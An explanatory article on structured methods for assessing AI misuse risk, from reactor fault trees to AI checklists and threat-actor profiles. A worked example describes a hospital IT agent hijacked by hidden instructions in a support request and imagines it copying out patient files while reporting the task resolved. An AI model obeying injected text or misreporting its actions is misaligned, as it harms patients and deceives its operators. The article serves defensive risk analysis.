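# Structured Methods for Assessing the Risk of Misuse and Failure of AI Systems

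## What structured risk assessment is and where it came from

Structured risk assessment is a family of methods for judging how much harm a system might cause and how likely that harm is. Each method specifies in advance the questions an assessor must answer, how to divide the problem into parts, or how to combine several answers into one result. The alternative is unstructured judgement, in which an expert studies the system and reaches an overall verdict however they think best. Engineers developed many structured methods for nuclear plants, aircraft and other technology whose failures can kill many people, and AI researchers have since borrowed them.

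Suppose a company is about to release an AI model that can write and run code, and wants to know whether criminals could use it for ransomware, which is software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. The company could ask an experienced security specialist, who tries the model for a week and reports that the risk is moderate and the release can go ahead. Or it could give the same specialist a list of questions about who will have access, what tools the model can reach and what misuse the company would notice. The specialist would then estimate separately how many criminal groups would try, how often each would attack, how often an attack would get through each stage, and how much a successful attack would cost. A formula chosen beforehand would turn those answers into an estimated yearly loss.

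The specialist may know just as much in both cases. But the second assessment is easier to dispute than "moderate" because a colleague who disagrees can point to the number she would change. Whether the second assessment is also more accurate has to be tested separately.

### The basic terms

A hazard is a source of possible harm, such as a model's skill at writing attack code. Risk also includes how likely the hazard is to cause damage. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, illustrated the distinction with the ocean, which is a hazard to everyone but a great risk to someone crossing it in a rowboat and a small one to someone crossing on the liner Queen Elizabeth. They wrote this symbolically as risk = hazard / safeguards, and concluded that adding safeguards can make a risk as small as people like but never zero.

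In cases of misuse, a threat actor is a person or group that would use the system to cause harm. A risk scenario is a specified sequence of events that leads from the hazard to the harm. For example, a ransomware group gets access to the model, uses it to break into a firm's network, locks the files and collects a payment. Likelihood is the chance that the scenario happens, and severity is the size of the harm if it does.

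Three more terms are used to separate the risk AI adds from the risk that would exist anyway. In an invented example, ransomware groups would carry out 40 successful attacks a year on mid-sized firms without useful help from AI, which is the baseline risk. With unrestricted use of the model they would carry out 60, so the uplift is 20 attacks a year, or a ratio of 1.5. If the company's safeguards stop half of the extra attacks, the residual risk is 50 attacks a year, including the 40 that would have happened without the model.

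### Kaplan and Garrick's three questions

To analyse a risk, for Kaplan and Garrick, is to answer three questions. What can happen? How likely is it? If it does happen, what are the consequences? Each line of the answer is a triplet of a scenario *s*, its probability *p* and its damage *x*, and the risk is the whole set of them:

R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, i = 1, 2, …, N

Engineers often use a shorter definition, probability multiplied by consequences, which TU Delft's *Definition of Risk* gives alongside this one. The result is in units such as euros per year. Kaplan and Garrick thought this definition misleading. Suppose there is a 30% chance next year of a ransomware attack costing a firm $2 million, and a 0.3% chance of one costing a hospital chain $200 million. The product is $600,000 in both cases, yet few people would treat the two alike. Kaplan and Garrick instead ordered the scenarios by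 damage and added up the probabilities, starting from the worst. If at most one of the two attacks can happen, the chance of losing at least $200 million is 0.3% and the chance of losing at least $2 million is 30.3%. Plotting these figures for many scenarios gives a risk curve, which Kaplan and Garrick considered to be the risk itself. If the assessor is unsure of the curve, a family of curves is needed to express the risk.

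They also had to decide what a probability means for an event that has never happened. They used "frequency" for the outcome of repeated trials and "probability" for a degree of confidence. A probability of 0.632 expresses the confidence anyone would have of drawing a number no higher than 632 from a well-mixed basket of coupons numbered 1 to 1,000. On this view, probabilities are needed precisely when data are lacking. This is reasonable, but a reader cannot tell from the number alone whether it is based on thousands of recorded pump failures or one person's hunch.

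Analysts also cannot list every scenario, as critics of reactor studies had pointed out. Kaplan and Garrick accepted this criticism. They added a category for all the scenarios the analysts had not thought of, and asked for its probability too.

### Three kinds of structure

Structured risk assessment methods differ in what they specify. Some specify what an assessor must consider, as a checklist does. Others specify how to break a large question into smaller ones, such as one for each stage of an attack. A third group specifies how to gather judgements and combine them into a result. This group includes expert elicitation, which is a set procedure for obtaining estimates and their uncertainty from experts, and scoring rules that add up points.

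A method can have one of these without the others. An assessor can work through a release checklist of fifty questions and then weigh the answers by intuition instead of by a rule. An analyst working alone can split a ransomware attack into eight stages and estimate a probability for each. Twenty experts can follow a strict procedure, with anonymous estimates and a second round after discussion, to estimate how many dollars of damage a model will cause next year without breaking that question into parts.

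Evidence that one kind of structure helps does not show that the others do. Even if checklists reduced oversights in a trial, we would still not know whether multiplying the estimates for each stage gives a better estimate of the total than asking for the total directly.

### The reactor safety study and its reception

Before 1975, American reactor safety relied mainly on listing possible accidents. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), then the regulator, made designers plan for a list of "design-basis accidents", such as a major rupture in the cooling system. Engineers used their judgement to decide which events were credible enough to include. Bartel (2016), in *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study*, a history for the AEC's successor, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), traces attempts to calculate risk from component events back to 1953, when the statistics director at General Electric's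 Hanford works proposed to examine each event in the chain leading to a disaster separately and then combine the results. Within eight months the company realised that it could not get realistic figures, because its staff had trouble imagining all the paths to failure and its statisticians and engineers did not know each other's fields.

A contractor tried again for a 1965 study and estimated the probability of a catastrophic accident at between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻¹⁶ a year. At the lower figure, a reactor would run on average for about 700,000 times the age of the universe before a major accident. AEC officials realized this could not be right and traced much of the error to common-cause failures. If two pumps each fail once in 1,000 demands, multiplying the rates gives one joint failure in a million demands, but only if the failures are independent. If the same crew has maintained both pumps wrongly,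 they fail together far more often.

The Reactor Safety Study, or WASH-1400, changed the field. It began in 1972 under Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at MIT, and Saul Levine of the AEC, who led a team of more than 50 people. The NRC published the final report in October 1975. The team relied on fault trees, diagrams that start from a failure and work back through "and" and "or" junctions to the component faults that could produce it. In the team's analysis of two reactors, small coolant leaks mattered more than people had thought, and the large pipe breaks that regulators had concentrated on mattered less. Accidents also looked more frequent than experts had assumed, but most looked less harmful.

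In its press release on the study, the NRC said that nuclear plants were about 10,000 times less likely to produce fatal accidents than other human activities, and the executive summary barely indicated how uncertain such figures were. After complaints from Congress, the NRC appointed a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis. The group praised the method but could not tell whether the accident probabilities were too high or too low, and it believed that the study had greatly understated its margins of error. The NRC accepted these findings in a January 1979 policy statement, which its chairman sent to Congress (Hendrie, 1979). The NRC withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary and no longer regarded the overall risk figure as reliable.

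The rejection was only partial, because in the same statement the Commission supported wider use of probabilistic risk assessment, as the approach had come to be called. Staff could use the techniques to rank accident sequences and compare designs, but could use them to state absolute failure probabilities for a subsystem only if they had adequate data and could either quantify the uncertainty or support a conservative analysis. In a December 1978 survey, which the NRC lawyer Stephen Lewis (1979) passed on to the parties in a licensing case, staff found only three uses of WASH-1400 that needed reconsidering.

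Two months after the policy statement, on 28 March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A relief valve stuck open, coolant drained away, and operators misled by their instruments shut down pumps they needed. Thomas Wellock, the agency's historian, wrote in the NRC's *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011) that WASH-1400 had identified small coolant losses and operator error as significant contributors to meltdown risk. Bartel is more guarded, writing that the team had identified the type of accident but not the actual sequence, and had analysed a different reactor design.

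The accident vindicated the team's list of what to worry about, but it is much weaker evidence about the study's numbers. *Evaluation of the Three Mile Island accident in the context of WASH-1400* noted that the accident came after about 400 reactor-years of commercial operation in the United States, and judged this consistent with the study's probability estimate. But the usual 95% interval for one event in that time runs from about one accident in 70 reactor-years to one in 16,000, so a single accident could hardly have tested the estimate.

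The NRC adopted probabilistic methods slowly. In 1990 it published a new assessment of five plants, using more than 15 years of additional data. The results resembled those of WASH-1400, though the estimated risks were somewhat lower. In a 1995 policy statement, the NRC called for more use of probabilistic methods in all regulatory matters to complement the older design rules, and in 1998 it issued a guide to using them in decisions about changes to individual plants. In *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, published by the American Nuclear Society, Wellock cautions against seeing this adoption as inevitable, since it followed decades of frustrated attempts.

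### From reactors to AI

Koessler and Schuett (2023), in *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, argued for borrowing risk assessment methods from older industries. They started from IEC 31010, an international standard on risk assessment, added methods from finance, aviation, nuclear power and biological laboratories, and selected ten that suited rare, catastrophic harms from AI. Three are for identifying risks, five for analysing them and two for deciding whether a risk is acceptable. They most strongly recommended risk taxonomies, the Delphi technique (a procedure for collecting and collating expert forecasts) and risk matrices (grids of likelihood against severity). They recommended checklists less strongly, as a way to spread routine decisions across an organisation.

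Koessler and Schuett did not select the fault tree, the central tool of WASH-1400. Other researchers had already drawn fault trees for scenarios in which a superintelligent AI takes control, but Koessler and Schuett suspected that such trees were too simple on their own. Reactor accidents result largely from component failures, while an AI catastrophe would also involve interacting political, economic and social events. They added that none of the ten techniques would be enough without direct tests of what models can do.

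By 2025 several groups were estimating AI risk numerically. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) argued that AI companies measure capabilities, which are only the source of the risk, but not the risk itself. Their method, developed at the research organisation SaferAI, uses all three kinds of structure. Analysts choose scenarios from set lists of actors, targets and methods of attack. They break each scenario down into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance of success at each step and the damage per success. They first estimate these quantities for attackers with little or no AI. Experts then judge how the quantities would change if attackers had a model with a certain benchmark score, and a computer simulation combines the estimates into a range of yearly losses.

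Other groups have made different choices, which Murray and colleagues describe in their survey of the field. Wisakanto and colleagues place likelihood and severity in broad bands instead of giving exact probabilities. Rodriguez and colleagues look for the steps in a cyberattack that take the most resources and ask how much AI reduces the resources needed.

Murray and colleagues describe the field as still in its infancy. They defend it partly because numerical forecasts can be shown to be wrong. If a model predicts a tenfold rise in damages and the yearly totals do not change, someone has to revise it, whereas a forecast of "significantly" more damage is compatible with almost any outcome. The argument is good, but it depends on records of harm that analysts can trace to AI. Such records are scarce, as Murray and colleagues concede, whereas reactor analysts had failure data for many of their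 components.

### Who assesses AI systems, and for what decisions

AI developers do much of the risk assessment themselves. Many have published frameworks that set capability thresholds, levels of model ability at which they promise stronger safeguards. Outside researchers also take part, sometimes before release. Koessler and Schuett note that OpenAI and Anthropic gave the Alignment Research Center early access to GPT-4 and Claude to test whether the models could copy themselves and acquire resources. Government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute test models too, and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI emphasises systematic risk modelling. Koessler and Schuett also cite a survey of 51 experts from companies, universities and civil society, in which 98% agreed that companies aiming to build human-level AI should assess risks before deployment, and 94% agreed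 that they should do so before training.

Developers use the results to decide whether to train or release a model, which safeguards to add, and which tests to run next. The results can also serve as evidence in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Some of these uses require more accurate estimates than others. A developer choosing between two safeguards needs to know only which one removes more risk, and an estimate that is wrong by a factor of ten may still rank them correctly if the error affects both alike. To show that expected damage stays below a fixed limit, the developer needs the absolute figure. US aviation rules, for example, require that failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing occur less than once in a billion flight hours. For AI, an absolute figure would have to rest on the kind of limited data that led the NRC in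 1979 to restrict its staff to comparisons.

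## Checklists: what an assessor must ask about a deployed system

A checklist sets out in advance what an assessor must look at before estimating anything. Without one, a security specialist might spend a week on a model's skill at writing attack code and never ask which passwords it will hold. If passwords are on the list, the specialist has to record an answer, even if it is only "don't know". The best-known trials of checklists come from medicine.

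An assessor must judge how much each answer matters before reaching a verdict. Suppose two systems each pass nine questions out of ten. One lacks a user manual, and the operator of the other cannot cut off its access to company servers. The second system is less safe, but the scores are equal. For the scores to reflect the difference, someone has to weight the questions, perhaps one point for the manual and twenty for the cut-off, and then defend those weights.

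*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) takes this extra step, scoring AI developers' safety policies on 65 weighted criteria. The evaluators noted, for example, that one policy had no procedure for finding new kinds of risk before deployment. A reader without a checklist could easily miss this omission because the policy contains no passage to object to. But the scores apply to written policies, so a developer with a thorough policy could score well even if its model is dangerous.

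Four sets of questions that researchers and officials have written for AI since 2024 have no such weights. They cover misuse, the developer's procedures, the setting in which a model runs, and the argument that a system is safe.

### From a possible misuse to an observed one

*The PPOu Framework* (Goldstein and Sastry, 2024) breaks down whether criminals will misuse a model into three questions about an AI system X and a malicious use Y. Is it plausible that X could do Y at all? How well does X perform at Y? Do people use X for Y in the real world? The name comes from plausibility, performance and observed use.

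The assessor first has to choose which misuse to assess. Goldstein and Sastry suggest asking experts, studying past incidents, working through published lists of risks, following policymakers' concerns, or searching a system methodically for weak points. They accept that the assessment can be no better than this choice, since an assessor can't evaluate a misuse that nobody has thought of.

One success is enough to show that a misuse is plausible. Testers usually look for one by red-teaming, which means acting as an attacker and trying to make the system do harm. They do not have to complete the harmful task. If a model can design new harmless chemicals, it may plausibly be able to design poisonous ones. A failure is harder to interpret, because the testers may not have found the right prompt or given the model the right tools. Goldstein and Sastry mention a paper in which adding "Take a deep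 breath" to the prompt improved a model's results. They suggest a safety margin, so that the assessor may count the misuse as plausible if a model falls just short and further training could close the gap.

The performance question covers quality, reliability, cost, ease of use and any advantage over tools attackers already have. In an exercise published in June 2023, MIT students got chatbots to suggest four potential pandemic pathogens and explain how to make them. Goldstein and Sastry point out that nobody had compared the chatbots with other tools, such as Google, so the exercise could not show that the chatbots made an attack easier. Later studies made that comparison and found mixed results.

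Field experiments are possible for some misuses, but nobody could ethically run one with a biological weapon. Goldstein and Sastry describe an experiment in which researchers sent letters to 7,132 US state legislators. People wrote some of the letters, and a language model wrote the rest. The legislators answered the model's letters only a few percent less often than the others, which suggests that someone could use a model to fake public opinion.

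Observed use divides into what people use the system for (application), who they are (actor) and how often they use it that way (frequency). Testers might expect terrorists to ask a model for a new chemical weapon, but find that they use it to plan the timing of an attack. The person asking about chemicals might turn out to work for a state with few chemists. One such request would also mean something different from weekly requests by dozens of groups. Goldstein and Sastry recall that US analysts in the 1980s feared public encryption code would help the Soviets break into American networks, but the threat that emerged was criminals using encryption to hide. Such evidence corrects bad guesses, but it comes only after deployment and includes only the misuse that someone has caught.

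### What the developer has to work out and record

The U.S. AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), published a longer list, mainly for developers, called *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (NIST AI 800-1, 2025). A dual-use foundation model is, roughly, a large general-purpose model that performs well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that could seriously threaten security or public health.

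The guidelines are voluntary, and the January 2025 text is the second draft released for public comment. Later that month President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, which had called for such guidelines. In June the government renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

The draft has seven objectives. Put as questions, they are:

1. How could malicious actors use the planned model, and how much harm could they do?
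2. Which safeguards will each dangerous capability need, and does the schedule leave time for them?
3. Could an outsider or an employee steal the model?
4. What can the model do in tests, and can a red team get past its safeguards?
5. Are the safeguards good enough for release?
6. How will the developer notice misuse after release and respond to it?
7. What will the developer disclose about all this?

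Each objective has suggested practices, and each practice has recommendations and a list of documents to keep. For the first objective, the developer writes "threat profiles" before training starts. A profile names the actor, the harm, the chain of tasks that leads to it, and the model's relevance to each task. In the ransomware case, a model might help a lot with entering the network and locking the files, but very little with collecting the payment.

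The recommendations on red-teaming are just as specific. The developer should compare the red team's expertise, time and resources with those of a real attacker, and make the task easier if the team has less of any of these. Afterwards, the developer should record the team's composition, goal, time and level of access, so that a reader can distinguish a month's work by three specialists from an afternoon's work by one employee, which a checklist item reading only "red-teaming done" would not allow.

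### Where the model runs

The institute stresses that misuse risk depends on attackers' motives and resources, the applications built on the model, and society's defences, as well as on the model itself. Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Chinese social enterprise working on AI safety, based their Frontier AI Risk Management Framework on a similar idea. They published version 1.0 in July 2025 and have since issued version 2.0. The framework's E-T-C scheme covers deployment environment, threat source and enabling capability.

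*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a companion to version 2.0, defines the deployment environment as the context in which the model operates and the constraints on it, including its users, regulation, infrastructure and oversight. A threat source is anything that could trigger harm, whether a malicious outsider, a flaw in the model or a human mistake. Enabling capabilities are the abilities that make a scenario possible when the model has no additional safeguards. An assessor should look especially for bottlenecks, which are abilities whose presence or absence determines whether the harm can happen.

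Tse and colleagues write that a change of environment can significantly alter a model's risk even if its capabilities stay the same. But according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), deployment context and affordances (the actions that a setting makes possible for a model) have received less systematic attention as sources of risk.

The definition of the environment is broad, so an assessor has to break it down. For a model connected to other software, the main items are its users, tools, permissions, network access and monitoring, and the defences of the people it might harm.

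An assessor should find out who can use the model and whether the operator can identify and remove them. A company that sells access over the internet can close an account, but it cannot take back the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) once it has published them. Tse and colleagues note that one release of weights reaches everyone from ordinary users to teams with a developer's resources. People who never log in can also influence a model. If it reads incoming email, anyone who knows the address can send it text, including instructions meant to mislead it.

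An assessor needs to know which tools a model has and what its permissions let it act on. The tools determine what kinds of action it can take, such as whether it can send emails itself or only draft them for a person to send. A model with read access to a folder can leak the contents, but it needs write access to change or delete them. The assessor also needs to know whose credentials the model uses, when they expire and which actions need a person's approval.

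Network access determines how far the effects of an action can spread. A model confined to one test machine can ruin only that machine, but a model with internet access can also send files out, download more software and contact other people's computers. The assessor has to test which connections the network blocks, because a written rule against outside connections does not prevent them.

To evaluate monitoring, the assessor needs to know what the operator records, who reads the records and how soon, and whether that person can stop the system. A provider that runs the model on its own servers can examine prompts and replies, but Tse and colleagues caution that it still sees little of what customers do with the results. Once people have downloaded the weights, the developer has no central point from which to monitor how they use the model.

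Tse and colleagues' fourth dimension is societal resilience, or R, which covers the defences of the people at risk. After a ransomware attack, a firm with recent offline backups may be able to restore its files without paying, while a clinic without any may have to close. A release crosses their risk threshold when E, T and C together exceed what R can absorb, so a capability that is acceptable in a well-defended society can be unacceptable in a poorly defended one. The threshold is hard to apply to published weights because they reach both societies at once.

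To decide whether "outpace" applies, Tse and colleagues recommend a holistic judgement across the dimensions rather than a separate test for each. E-T-C therefore specifies what the assessor considers, but she decides how to weigh it.

### One model, two deployments

Suppose the company from the ransomware example deploys its model in two ways. On a public website, the model is a chat assistant that receives and returns text. The company also sells it to a group of hospitals as an agent, a system that carries out tasks by itself, which they use to handle computer faults. Both deployments use the same weights, but most of the answers about the environment are different.

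| Question | Chat assistant | Hospital agent |
|---|---|---|
| Who can put text in front of it? | Anyone who opens an account | Twelve technicians, and anyone who sends a support request |
| What tools does it have? | None | A command line, file access and the support system |
| What do its permissions cover? | Nothing outside the conversation | Patient files, servers and backups |
| What can it reach? | Nothing | The hospitals' network and the internet |
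| What must the operator monitor? | Prompts and replies | Commands, file changes and outgoing data as well |
| Whose defences matter? | Those of any organisation a user attacks | The hospitals', with the agent already inside them |

A ransomware group can ask the chat assistant for attack code or a convincing email, but its members still have to carry out the attack themselves. They might instead use the agent by sending the help desk a support request that contains hidden instructions. If the agent follows those instructions, the group may not need to steal a password, because the agent already has a valid account that can change patient files and backups.

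The three PPOu questions therefore need different tests for the chat assistant and the agent. For the chat assistant, a tester could check whether it writes code that actually locks files, then compare that code with what criminals can already buy. For the agent, she would need a copy of the hospital network where she could plant false support requests and count how often they work. A suitable comparison would be an attacker who has stolen a technician's password.

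Capability changes least, since the agent knows no more about ransomware than the chat assistant does. But a low score in a test without tools is weak evidence of what the agent can do. Goldstein and Sastry warn that tools and the chance to retry a task can bring out abilities that nobody had seen, and the U.S. AI Safety Institute recommends evaluating a model again when someone builds it into a larger system.

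Monitoring changes more than the table shows. Schuett, Williams and colleagues, who work with the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) in Oxford, commented on the first NIST draft in *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*. They noted that signs of misuse may not be obvious from an agent's outputs, since an agent can change its surroundings. The hospital agent could copy out a thousand patient files and then report that it had resolved the request. If several agents work together, each one's outputs may look harmless. Schuett and colleagues proposed monitoring the effects of an agent's actions as well as its outputs, and suggested ways for agents to identify themselves to the people and software they deal with.

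Some of the changes reduce risk. The chat assistant may have a million users whom the company barely knows, while the agent has twelve, all employed by the hospitals. The hospitals can also quickly revoke the agent's access to the backups, without retraining anything, which would remove one of the worst outcomes. An assessor can identify these differences with the checklist but cannot use it to determine which deployment is riskier overall. That also requires estimates, because the assessor must compare a small contribution to many possible attacks with a large contribution to one.

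### Looking for holes in the safety argument

The developer may then use its answers in a safety case, for instance to argue that the hospital agent does not pose an unacceptable cyber risk. A defeater is information that calls part of such an argument into question. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, February 2025) contains a checklist of 19 possible defeaters for "inability" arguments, which claim that a model lacks the ability to cause a given harm, here through cyberattacks.

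The questions fall into four groups:

- **Reasoning (four questions).** Does each step follow from the one before? Does any claim assume the conclusion? Do key terms keep the same meaning throughout? Has the team allowed enough time to fill the remaining gaps?
- **The future (six).** Has the team considered attackers with new capabilities, uses it did not intend, different kinds of abuser including insiders, and interactions with other technology? Has it prepared for rare extreme events, and acknowledged that some risks are unpredictable?
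- **Completeness (three).** Has the team assessed the infrastructure around the system? Has it tested for side effects of its own improvements? Are the assumptions in separate safety cases compatible?
- **Bias (six).** Has the team looked for contrary evidence, compared its tests with independent baselines, reconsidered its first impressions, and gone beyond the risks that come easily to mind? Has it listened to lesser-known experts, and has someone inside the team constantly challenged the argument?

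Suppose the company reused its safety case for the chat assistant when it sold the agent to the hospitals. The infrastructure question would expose the mistake, because the old safety case didn't cover the backups or the agent's account. The question about key terms might also expose it. In the chat assistant's safety case, "uplift" could mean help with writing attack code, but an attacker who takes control of the agent may not need any code.

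Barrett and colleagues also suggest a category of "contextual doubt" for uncertainties outside the developer's control that affect safety. They relate it to the operational design domain, the specific conditions in which engineers intend a system to operate safely. For example, if a developer specifies "text only, no credentials", the safety case stops applying once a customer connects the model to the customer's own servers.

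### Objections to checklists

People can complete a checklist without thinking. Barrett and colleagues cite a survey in which some experts said that safety cases might become a "box-checking exercise" without thorough external evaluation. A developer has a particular reason to be careless, since it usually wants to conclude that the system is safe. Barrett and colleagues therefore want the team itself to attack the safety argument first, then colleagues elsewhere in the organisation, then outsiders. They compare this to a trial, in which the biases of the defence and prosecution largely cancel out.

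Their main example is an external review that found a missile defence system might launch by accident. One participant said the review succeeded partly because the reviewers had no strong wish to confirm that the system was safe. This is encouraging, but it is a single case, and opposing biases cancel only if both sides have enough time and information. Goldstein and Sastry note that outside testers of AI models often have to sign non-disclosure agreements, and think researchers should find out whether these stop testers from speaking publicly about dangers.

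Checklists also go out of date. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (July 2025), a technical report that applied the E-T-C scheme, found that no tested model had crossed the "yellow line", or early-warning level, for cyber offence. The researchers limited this finding to "current deployment conditions". Seven months later, they added 17 difficult scenarios to their cyber benchmark for version 1.5 of the report (2026).

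Tse and colleagues propose that developers retest the affected parts of a system after any material change to its training data, later training, architecture, tools, agent abilities or release method. This is better than a yearly review, which could leave a new tool untested for months, but it only works if the developer knows about the change. A hospital technician can give an agent access to another server in a few minutes, and the developer may never hear of it, so whoever controls the permissions needs a checklist too.

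Some questions are too vague to be much use. Anyone can truthfully tick the defeater checklist's item on acknowledging that some risks are unpredictable. Schuett and colleagues found a related problem in the first NIST draft, which left "threshold", "risk threshold" and "risk tolerance" undefined even though deployment decisions depended on them. Two developers could have interpreted the same advice differently. Schuett and colleagues proposed definitions for these terms. For example, they defined a risk threshold as a threshold based on the probability and severity of harm.

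More precise wording helps, but nobody can foresee every use of a general-purpose model, so a checklist for such models has to keep some open questions. An assessor can still demand evidence for the answers. Instead of "Have you considered insiders?", which is easy to answer with a yes, the assessor can ask "Which employees could copy the weights, and who would notice?", which has to be answered with names.

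Schuett and colleagues had a more basic complaint, that the first NIST draft asked developers for risk estimates without guidance on how to make them. They wanted suggestions on whether the estimates should be numerical, who should make them, and how to combine estimates from several people. They also wanted NIST to say which practices mattered most, so that developers could decide where to put their resources.

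The institute's second draft partly addresses the complaint about estimates. For each threat profile, the developer should estimate the likelihood and impact of harm, in numbers as well as words if possible. It should compare the model with tools that attackers already have, consider how many attackers there might be and how capable they are, allow for existing barriers, and report where it is uncertain. Where the information exists, it should also compare its past predictions with the actual impact of similar models. This last comparison is the most valuable item on the list because it could reveal that a developer's estimates are consistently wrong.

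But the recommendations for this practice do not cover who should make the estimates or how to combine them. A developer could follow every recommendation using one employee's guess for each threat profile, as long as the employee considered everything on the list and acknowledged being unsure.

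## Threat actors: skills, resources and adaptation

An assessor can't estimate much from a threat profile that names the actor only as "a ransomware group", because that might be two students with a rented server or fifty people on salaries. A usable profile covers the actor's skill, money, time, people, access, intent and tolerance of being caught.

Someone who can break into a network may still be bad at getting useful work out of a language model, so these are separate skills. Money, time and people limit how many attempts a group can make and how far its members can specialise. Access means whatever the group already has that could help it get in, such as a stolen password or a friend in a hospital's IT department.

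A group's intent determines what harm it seeks and when it will stop. Criminals who want a ransom from a hospital have a reason to keep its files recoverable, since a victim who can't get them back has little reason to pay. A group that wants to close the hospital has no reason to preserve the files. How much attackers fear being caught affects which safeguards work. A criminal who fears arrest may avoid a model whose provider checks identity documents and keeps logs. These checks may not deter someone who expects to die in the attack or to be protected by their own government.

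### Five levels of operation

In 2024, RAND, an American research organisation, published a scale of cyber operations in a report on preventing the theft of model weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) uses the same scale for the theft of research ideas. OC stands for operational capacity, and the budgets are upper limits for a single operation.

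| Level | People | Time | Budget | What they start with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateur attempts | One, with limited professional expertise | Several days | $1,000 | Nothing |
| OC2: professional opportunistic efforts | One, broadly capable | Several weeks | $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure |
| OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | $1 million | Major attack infrastructure or, for an insider, access |
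| OC4: standard operations by leading institutions | 100, from several professions | A year | $10 million | Vast infrastructure and help from a state |
| OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | 1,000, years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | Infrastructure and access built up over decades |

The OC scale grades each operation rather than the person or group behind it. An experienced hacker carries out an OC1 operation when she sends the same malicious link to a million addresses, and an OC2 operation when she spends three weeks targeting one hospital. The most capable states can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year but only a handful of OC5 operations. Whether a state could steal a particular model therefore depends partly on how much it wants that model, and a developer may attract higher-level operations as its models become more valuable.

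RAND acknowledges that a single scale simplifies how attackers vary in funding, expertise, numbers, infrastructure and access. Insiders fit the scale badly because a disgruntled researcher, for example, may have no money or helpers but can already log in. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues keep insiders in OC3 because a robust defence against them takes about as much investment as one against a criminal syndicate, although the measures only partly overlap. At this level, the scale therefore reflects the defender's costs as well as the attacker's resources.

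RAND also gathered expert opinion on how feasible each method of attack would be for attackers at each level. The scores account for whether attackers would accept the cost and risk, so a low score can mean that they couldn't carry out the attack or that they wouldn't want to. Each score applies to a single operation. If one attempt has a 2% chance of success, 100 independent attempts have an 87% chance of succeeding at least once, so an assessor also has to estimate the number of attackers.

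In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) modelled nine kinds of attack, including OC3 ransomware and OC4 disruption of infrastructure. In some of their models AI gave more help to weaker attackers, who have the most to learn, but in others it gave more help to stronger ones. This is a reason to estimate the effect of AI separately for each level. The results are only weak evidence about how much AI helps attackers, because human experts estimated its effect for just one of the nine scenarios and the team used language models to simulate experts for the rest.

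### A profile with six dimensions

Each OC level sets several resources together, so a move from one person to ten also raises the budget to $1 million. Real attackers often have more of one resource than another. For example, no OC level fits well the hypothetical extremist described in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026), who has graduate training in microbiology, access to a university laboratory and months to work, but acts alone and has less than $1,000.

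Zhang's taxonomy, a master's project submitted at Tsinghua University in June 2026, grades an actor separately on six dimensions. He designed it mainly for developers who publish their models' weights and so can't withdraw a model if they later find that they planned for the wrong kind of attacker.

| Dimension | Lowest tier | Highest tier |
|---|---|---|
| Technical sophistication (skill with AI) | Writes prompts in an existing interface | Achieves things the field thought impossible |
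| Prior domain knowledge | None that is relevant | Intuitive mastery |
| Organisational capacity | One person or a small cluster | An institution of 100 or more |
| Operational infrastructure | Publicly available resources | Large, permanent facilities |
| Financial capacity | Under $1,000 | Over $10 million |
| Time horizon | Under 24 hours | Over six months |

Infrastructure has four tiers and every other dimension has five. That makes 29 tiers and 12,500 possible profiles.

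Zhang derived the dimensions from RAND's OC levels, a later RAND report on biological risks from AI agents, an analysis of how to deter weapons of mass destruction, and Lockheed Martin's Cyber Kill Chain, which divides a cyberattack into seven stages. He then set the tiers using theories of expertise and terrorist organisation, or records of past attacks. For the funding tiers, he started from a study of forty terrorist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013, nearly all of which cost less than $50,000, where he set a boundary. Higher tiers include the September 11 attacks, at about $900,000 in 2026 prices, and the sarin programme of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, at about $69 million.

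The evidence for the time tiers is weaker. For terrorism, Zhang used the length of preparation in 272 American cases. For cyberattacks, he used the time intruders spent inside a network before detection, which had a median of 14 days in 2025. He accepts that these are different phases of an attack and treats both as rough proxies. The cyber figure also depends on how alert the defenders were, so it is poor evidence of the attackers' patience.

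Zhang wants to fill a gap in the tests that developers run before release. In April 2026 he examined the safety policies of twelve developers for descriptions of the people they were worried about. Magic, which develops coding models, gave an unusually specific description of a malicious actor as skilled as a talented computer science undergraduate, with three months and $1 million to spend on computing. Microsoft wrote of a "low-skilled actor". Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia did not describe an actor. DeepSeek and MiniMax, which publish their models' weights, have taken little part in the discussion.

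A tester who hasn't specified a threat actor has no principled way to choose test conditions. Zhang gives the example of choosing whether to count a model as capable if it succeeds once in five attempts or once in 100. The second rule suits an attacker who can make 100 attempts and tell which one worked. If two laboratories choose differently, their results are not comparable, even when both report "uplift to novices".

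Zhang contrasts the lone microbiologist with five criminals who are fairly good with AI and have at least $50,000, but want to finish within a week and know little about their target. For the microbiologist, who already knows the biology, he suggests testing whether a model helps trained scientists plan. For the criminals, he suggests several sessions in which a model helps research a target. A tester who described both as "moderately capable" might miss these differences and use the same test for both.

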